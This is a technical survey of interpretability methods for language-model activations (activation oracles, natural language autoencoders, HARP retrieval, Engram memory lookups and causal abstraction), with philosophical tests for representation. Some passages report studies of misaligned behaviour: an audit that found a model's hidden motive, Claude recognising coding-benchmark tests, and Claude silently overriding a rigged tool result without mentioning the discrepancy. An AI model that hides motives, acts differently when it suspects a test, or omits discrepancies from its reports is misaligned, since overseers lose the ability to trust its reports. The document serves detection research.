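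$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This gives the added vector the same length as $h$. If $h$ has length 50 and $v$ has length 200, the software shrinks $v$ to a quarter of its length before adding it.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some asked about a model's system prompt, others asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive, and the rest asked for up to 20 tokens before or after the position of the activations. This last task rewards the oracle for recovering nearby text, which creates a problem called text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that alone. For example, an oracle that recovers "the animal that spins webs" can answer "spider" even if the activation contains nothing about spiders.

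To test whether oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, can extract information that isn't in the text, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional people, such as their favourite foods. They then gave the models only a person's name and asked an oracle about the activations. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for models not trained on the facts. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles must have extracted something beyond the text. However, the fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of questions correctly when asked directly. The oracles may have missed the facts, or the models may not have retrieved them while processing only a name.

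Oracles also guess, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles on a narrower dataset and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10%. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An analyst can catch some of this by rewording the question and asking the same question about unrelated activations. For example, an oracle that reports an animal in a passage about tax law is probably responding to the question rather than to the activations.

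### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question, so it has no such cue. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The training objective is to make the squared error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

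Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output and $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance.

Both parts of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, after which the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. The autoencoders they evaluated explained 60% to 80%.

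The objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. The researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes only slightly reduced the variance explained, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False statements remained common, however, and their rate stayed about the same during training. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, a verbaliser named a specific source that the text did not mention. A description with such an error can mislead a reader and still allow good reconstruction, because the false claim can point the reconstructor to roughly the right subject. Deleting a single false claim hurt reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text.

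On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could measure this only for claims about the text, because they had no record of the model's reasoning to check against. The initial summaries may also have influenced the wording of claims about reasoning, since the researchers had asked Opus 4.5 to write them by imagining what a language model reading the text must be thinking about.

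Editing a description can test whether it captures something that affects the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description's theme from rabbits to mice. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. This steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

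A second experiment shows that such edits do more than promote the words they contain. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included code that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit contained no number.

The researchers also studied a case in which Claude ignored a tool's result. They rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated 491 before the call and then used that value. An attribution graph supported this, showing that Claude attended to both numbers but more strongly to the one it had calculated.

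Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an audit of a model with a hidden motive. Without access to the model's training data, an automated investigator found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used the autoencoders, and in less than 3% when it used other interpretability tools. The layer mattered, because text from autoencoders trained at a later layer described some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

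Anthropic also found signs that Claude recognised a test in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers described 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test, so these figures don't measure how strongly Claude suspected one.

Other scores improved less. On one set of classification questions, accuracy rose from 83% to 86% during the reinforcement learning for Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their evaluations of this kind, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing autoencoders. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates a description of about 500 tokens for each activation.

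### HARP: searching instead of training

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether trained methods find anything that an analyst couldn't get by searching through example activations. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. A language model then investigates a new activation without seeing the text it came from:

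1. It finds the most similar stored activations and reads their texts.
2. It guesses a theme that several of them share.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme to get a direction.
4. It removes that direction from the new activation and searches again.

If the theme no longer appears in the new results, the agent accepts that theme and looks for another. To detect a chosen concept, the agent writes pairs of sentences that differ in that concept and builds a probe from their activations.

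| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| User's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Concept detection, all examples (AUROC) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Concept detection, closely related examples (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The first two tests used models trained to conceal information. Balasubramanian and Feizi say in their abstract that HARP outperforms oracles at recovering secrets, but the oracle did better on secret words. Karvonen and colleagues had reported only 21% for an oracle on the same set of secret-word models. They used activations from across the whole prompt, whereas Balasubramanian and Feizi used a single position and also accepted related words, such as "music" for "song".

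HARP found most of the secret words with one search, so a test like this can't show that an oracle does more than retrieve similar examples. The result also doesn't show that oracles work by retrieval, because HARP searched a general collection of text, not the oracle's training data. The comparison did not include natural language autoencoders. Balasubramanian and Feizi call for benchmarks that require more than retrieval.

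HARP can fail when its database has nothing similar. It did poorly on summaries of Congressional bills until the researchers added some legal documents to the database, which required no retraining. Texts with similar activations may also share wording rather than meaning, so the agent can write sentences with the same surface form but without the suspected concept and compare them. Because its tools are linear, HARP can't express concepts that depend on several steps or that no single direction can isolate.

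### One hidden step in five readouts

For the prompt about legs, the five methods might report the middle step as follows. Only the first readout comes from an experiment, and the others are invented:

| Method | Readout | How it could mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "spider" near the top of the list | The answer may not depend on it | Swap "spider" for "ant" and look for "6" |
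| Patchscopes | "spider, an animal with eight legs" | The second run may have worked out the legs | Insert activations from earlier layers and unrelated prompts |
| Activation oracle | "The animal is a spider" | The question assumes there is an animal | Ask the same question about a text with no animals |
| Natural language autoencoder | "A question about spiders; a number comes next" | "Spiders" may be a guess from the topic | Change "spiders" to "ants" in the description and steer with the difference |
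| HARP | A theme of spiders, with example texts | The examples may share only the word "webs" | Compare with texts about webs that don't involve spiders |

This prompt makes a poor test of the last four methods, because anyone who recovers its wording can guess "spider". The analyst could instead replace "spider" with "ant" in the activation and apply each method to the result. The prompt would still imply a spider, but the part of the activation that changed the answer would represent an ant. A method that still produced "spider" might be relying on traces of the prompt. Agreement between an oracle and an autoencoder would not rule this out, since both could be relying on the same traces.

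## Establishing what an internal reference means

Finding a lookup takes a lot of work in most networks. Some recent models, however, fetch numbered entries from a built-in memory table, so anyone who runs one can log exactly which entries it fetched at each token. An analyst still has to work out what those entries mean.

### Networks with built-in memory tables

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced some of a transformer's MLP layers with memory layers. Each entry in the memory has a learned key and a learned value. The layer compares a query $q$ with the keys $K$, keeps the $k$ best matches $I$, and mixes their values $V_I$:

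$$I = \text{top-}k(Kq), \qquad y = \mathrm{softmax}(K_I\,q)\,V_I$$

This resembles attention, except that the keys and values stay fixed after training. The layer avoids comparing the query with a million keys at every token by splitting the query in half and comparing each half with 1,024 half-keys. Each pair of half-keys stands for one entry, so 2,048 comparisons cover $1{,}024^2$, or about a million, entries. In a model with 373 million base parameters, three such layers raised the score on a set of trivia questions from 17.7 to 28.1.

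*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design developed at DeepSeek that calculates which table rows to read instead of searching for a matching key. Fixed formulas called hash functions turn the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers. There are eight tables for each phrase length, each with its own hash function. The row numbers depend only on the text, so an analyst can calculate them before the model runs.

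The context determines how strongly the fetched rows affect the model. If $e_t$ contains all the rows fetched at position $t$, joined end to end, and $h_t$ is the residual stream there, the layer adds

$$\alpha_t\, W_V e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The gate $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. In the original design, a short convolution also blends in the results from nearby positions.

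The released model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the rows and gates of every lookup the model made on 4,000 questions about little-known subjects. For the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", and the model correctly named Anthony Burgess. Setting all the tables to zero lowered accuracy on such questions from 52.4% to about 15.6%, though the answers were still well formed.

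### What the log leaves open

The log gives the exact row, but several phrases may share that row. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash distinguishes about 99,000 tokens after merging variants such as capitalized forms, which allows 9.8 billion two-token phrases. Each table has about 16 million rows, so a row corresponds to about 600 possible phrases on average, although most of them never occur. *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that a row's value is ambiguous when unrelated phrases share it. Using several tables helps, because phrases that share a row in one table rarely share one in the others. But the content then belongs to the combination of rows, so labelling each row separately could miss it.

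*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a case where individual memory entries don't explain the answer, even when they are labelled. The model writes to memory as it reads, so the researchers could trace every entry to its source tokens. When the model had to find a six-digit number in a long text, some of the entries it retrieved were wrong, but together they produced the right number.

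The same row can also matter in one sentence and hardly at all in another. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate, and Chen and colleagues summed the squares of the four gates. For a row fetched at "a good", the total was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" (0.0456) as in "there is a good and clear reason" (0.0008), although the vector was identical.

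A model can fetch rows constantly without using them. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes an Engram-style memory that fetched 16 rows for every token. During training the memory's gates almost closed, averaging between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the memory from the larger model changed its loss on ordinary text from 0.733898 to 0.733894 bits per byte. A log of that model would contain a huge number of lookups that had almost no effect on its predictions.

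### Three conditions for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions for representation, widely accepted in philosophy, into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks of a theory rather than a strict definition.

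Suppose an analyst claims that the vector fetched at "Pianoplayers" represents the book's author. To test whether the vector carries that information, the analyst would train a probe to predict authors from the vectors fetched at many titles. One vector isn't enough, because a vector is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. The probe should also work on titles it wasn't trained on, because it could memorise the vectors of the training titles. For example, the analyst could train it on some of Burgess's novels and test it on others.

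Even tree rings meet the information condition. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that they carry information about a tree's age whether or not any system uses it.

To test whether the model uses information about the author, researchers can ablate that information and leave other properties, such as the book's language, intact. Zeroing the tables is too crude because it removes everything in them. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in an earlier Engram model, the model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual benchmarks but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This suggests that the tables mainly supply facts that aren't in the prompt. But they note that the model had never run without its memory in training, so some of the drop in scores may come from the unfamiliar conditions. The result also doesn't show what any single lookup contributes.

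When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model wrongly named Ellen Gilchrist as the author of *The Pianoplayers*. Across all the questions, accuracy did not measurably fall when they used the compressed tables only to calculate the gates. It fell by 4 percentage points when they used them only for the values, so the errors came mainly from damaged content.

Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all, and either could explain the wrong answer. Compression may have erased the author, so that the rest of the network produced a name without that information. If the compressed vector does misrepresent the author, probes should decode "Gilchrist" from it, and changing only that part of the vector to "Burgess" should correct the answer. Chen and colleagues, who wanted to save memory, didn't test this.

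*Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about it less general. *Use and usability* (2026) shows that calling a state wrong requires an assumption about its purpose or about which formats the system can use. For example, a state that responds to both faces and face-like objects is wrong about the objects only if its purpose is to detect faces.

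The same problem arises with the novel that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Retrieving "Paris" is a mistake if the question is about the novel, but correct if it is about geography. Harding holds that a representation is incorrect relative to what the system has learned or evolved to do. An analyst should therefore state the task before calling the content wrong.

### From a concept to a proposition

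Even if a state meets all three conditions and represents Paris, the analyst still doesn't know what the model takes to be true of Paris. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes finding the concepts a system uses from finding its propositional attitudes. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

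Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the analyst knows the whole proposition, the system could hold it as a goal, a belief or a supposition, and each would lead to different behaviour.

Consider four sentences that contain the same false clause:

- "Paris hosted the 1936 Olympics."
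- "Ann thinks that Paris hosted the 1936 Olympics."
- "Suppose that Paris hosted the 1936 Olympics."
- "It is a myth that Paris hosted the 1936 Olympics."

The Engram tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash use phrases of at most four tokens, so from the fourth token of the shared clause onwards, the model fetches the same rows in all four sentences. The row numbers there can't be used to tell whether the text asserts the claim, attributes it to Ann, supposes it or denies it. Any difference must lie in the gates or elsewhere in the network. A verbal readout such as "Paris hosted the Olympics" doesn't specify the attitude either.

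The analyst needs evidence about how concepts fit together to form a proposition. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps of binding IDs provide some of this, because they changed only which person the model linked to which country. To identify an attitude, the analyst can keep the proposition fixed and vary the attitude, as in the four sentences. A direction that represents the model's own belief should change what the model itself asserts, but not its report of what Ann thinks. It should also affect related answers, such as which city hosted the Games before London in 1948.

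Chalmers also distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from stored attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. A row that the model isn't currently fetching could at most be part of a stored attitude. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. An Engram log is much easier to produce but records only which rows the model fetched.

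Some people doubt that a language model can believe anything. Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by using a broader category of states that don't require a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. An analyst can look for states with these roles in a language model without first deciding whether it has a mind.

### Whether the state refers to the world

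A network trained only on text has never encountered Paris, so its "Paris" state might relate only to other words. The symbol grounding problem is an older version of this worry, about programs that manipulate symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates it for networks that compute with vectors.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes several kinds of grounding and argues that the central one is referential, meaning a connection between a state and the thing it is about. It argues that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned on human ratings, have this connection because their history connects them to the world in the right way. It also argues that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection.

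Human ratings could matter because next-word prediction rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. A rater who marks down a false claim about Paris makes the reward depend partly on the city itself. But raters may reward answers that merely sound right, so the reward could depend only weakly on the subject itself when the subject is obscure.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives more weight to relational grounding, which concerns how states relate to one another. It suggests that when people use words to refer to things, they leave patterns in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations inside the model. This could explain how a text-trained network gets an organised "Paris" state. Someone who considers reference essential can still ask what makes that state about the actual city.

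If reference depends on history, experiments on activations can't establish it. Two networks could have identical weights even though one learned from human writing about Paris and the other learned from the same sequence of characters, produced by a random process in a world without cities. Every probe and patch would give the same result in both, but only the first network's states would have a history that connects them to Paris. Evidence of reference would have to come from the training data and feedback. An analyst who only wants to predict the model's answers can leave this question open.

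### Testing a whole algorithm

The claims so far concern single states, but a more ambitious claim is that a network's states work together as the steps of a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a framework for testing such claims. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, finds a map from the network's activations to those variables, and checks whether swapping a variable's value has the predicted effect.

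One of their tasks has four items. The network must decide whether the answer to "do the first two match?" is the same as the answer to "do the last two match?" The proposed algorithm stores the first answer as $L$ and the second as $R$, then compares them:

| Run | Items | $L$ | $R$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| Source | D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
| Base with $L$ from the source | A, A, B, C | no | no | yes |

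Both ordinary runs output "no", but the swap should produce "yes". Copying the source's answer wouldn't produce that result.

A network might spread $L$ over many neurons. The researcher therefore uses a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to rewrite the activation in new coordinates and assigns some of them to $L$. The swap replaces those coordinates and then converts the result back:

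$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_L,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of new swaps that give the predicted output. The simplest $\phi$ uses the neurons as they are, a linear one rotates the coordinates, and a nonlinear one can itself be a neural network.

### When almost any algorithm fits

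Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
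5. The network solves the task.

Every input has its own activation, so $\phi$ can encode the entire input in each group of coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates contain codes for two different inputs, a combination that no normal run produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any activation that gives the algorithm's answer, and at least one exists by the third assumption. In the example, the map would send this pair to an activation that makes the network output "yes". The map then computes the algorithm's answer itself, so the test provides little evidence about the network.

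The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

They also trained such maps on Pythia language models using the name task, where the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But under a nonlinear map, models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly even with random weights. These untrained models don't satisfy the fifth assumption. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

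The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it. In the matching task, a third algorithm that stored the first item scored only about 50%, even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute the low score to the map's limited capacity.

### How to keep the test informative

One reply is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the trick in the proof, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. This may be partly because researchers usually search with linear maps.

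Even a linear map can be complicated. A rotation of $n$ coordinates has $n(n-1)/2$ free parameters, which is 120 for 16 coordinates and 523,776 for 1,024.

Another reply is to require that the map generalise. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect information about the network and its activations. Testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough, because the untrained Pythia models passed that test. A harder test would keep the map fixed and change the sentence templates or the task. Feucht and colleagues did something similar when they used directions fitted on ordinary sums to change answers about months.

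A third reply is to prefer the simplest map that works. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so it helps to run the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. Suppose a linear map scores 95% on the trained network and 55% on the untrained one, while a nonlinear map scores 100% on both. The linear result is better evidence, because its 40-point gap must come from training.

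Sutter and colleagues object that no principled way exists to balance accuracy against simplicity, and that the same dispute over probes was never settled. But an analyst can at least choose the type of map before seeing the scores and report results for several types. The analyst also needs to compare rival algorithms directly. An algorithm that stores only $L$ makes no prediction about swapping $R$, so a network could pass every test of $L$ without storing $R$.

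### From a fetched entry to its meaning

Before running any experiment, the analyst should write down the claim, the task and at least one rival reading. For the lookup at "Pianoplayers", the claim might be that the fetched vector represents Anthony Burgess as the author. One rival is that it represents only "an English novelist", and another is that it simply raises the score of the token "Anthony". The analyst can then work through the following claims in order:

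| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fetches something here | A log of the rows, or patching in a network without tables | The same output after patching in an unrelated item's activation |
| The fetched vector matters for this answer | Ablation of this lookup alone, compared with other lookups that have similar gates | A nearly closed gate, or no change in the answer |
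| It carries information about the author | A probe that works on new titles and beats one that sees only the text | Success only on titles from the probe's training data |
| The model uses that information | A change to the author part alone that produces the predicted name, while answers about the book's language stay the same | Damage to every answer about the book |
| The vector can be wrong about the author | A wrong answer whose author can be decoded from the vector, and which a change to that part corrects | A wrong answer with no author in the vector |
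| The model represents "Burgess wrote *The Pianoplayers*" | Different effects for "wrote" and "reviewed" with the same person and book | The same effect whatever the relation |
| The model treats this as true | Prompts that assert, deny, suppose and quote the claim, with effects on the model's own later assertions | A state that is equally active, with the same effects, in all four |
| The lookup is a step in a particular algorithm | Swaps that succeed with a simple map on new templates, fail on an untrained copy, and rule out a rival algorithm | An equally good match in the untrained copy |
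| The state refers to the actual writer | A training history that connects the state to facts about him, plus an argument that this kind of connection is enough | No such connection, on accounts that require one |

Most analyses won't need all of the last three claims. Someone repairing a wrong answer may only need to know that the model uses the vector to choose an author, but someone investigating whether a model deceived a user also has to know what the model treated as true.

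A conclusion should match the strongest claim the evidence supports. If the experiments show only that the model uses this vector to name Burgess, the analyst can say so, but can't say that the model believes Burgess wrote the book.
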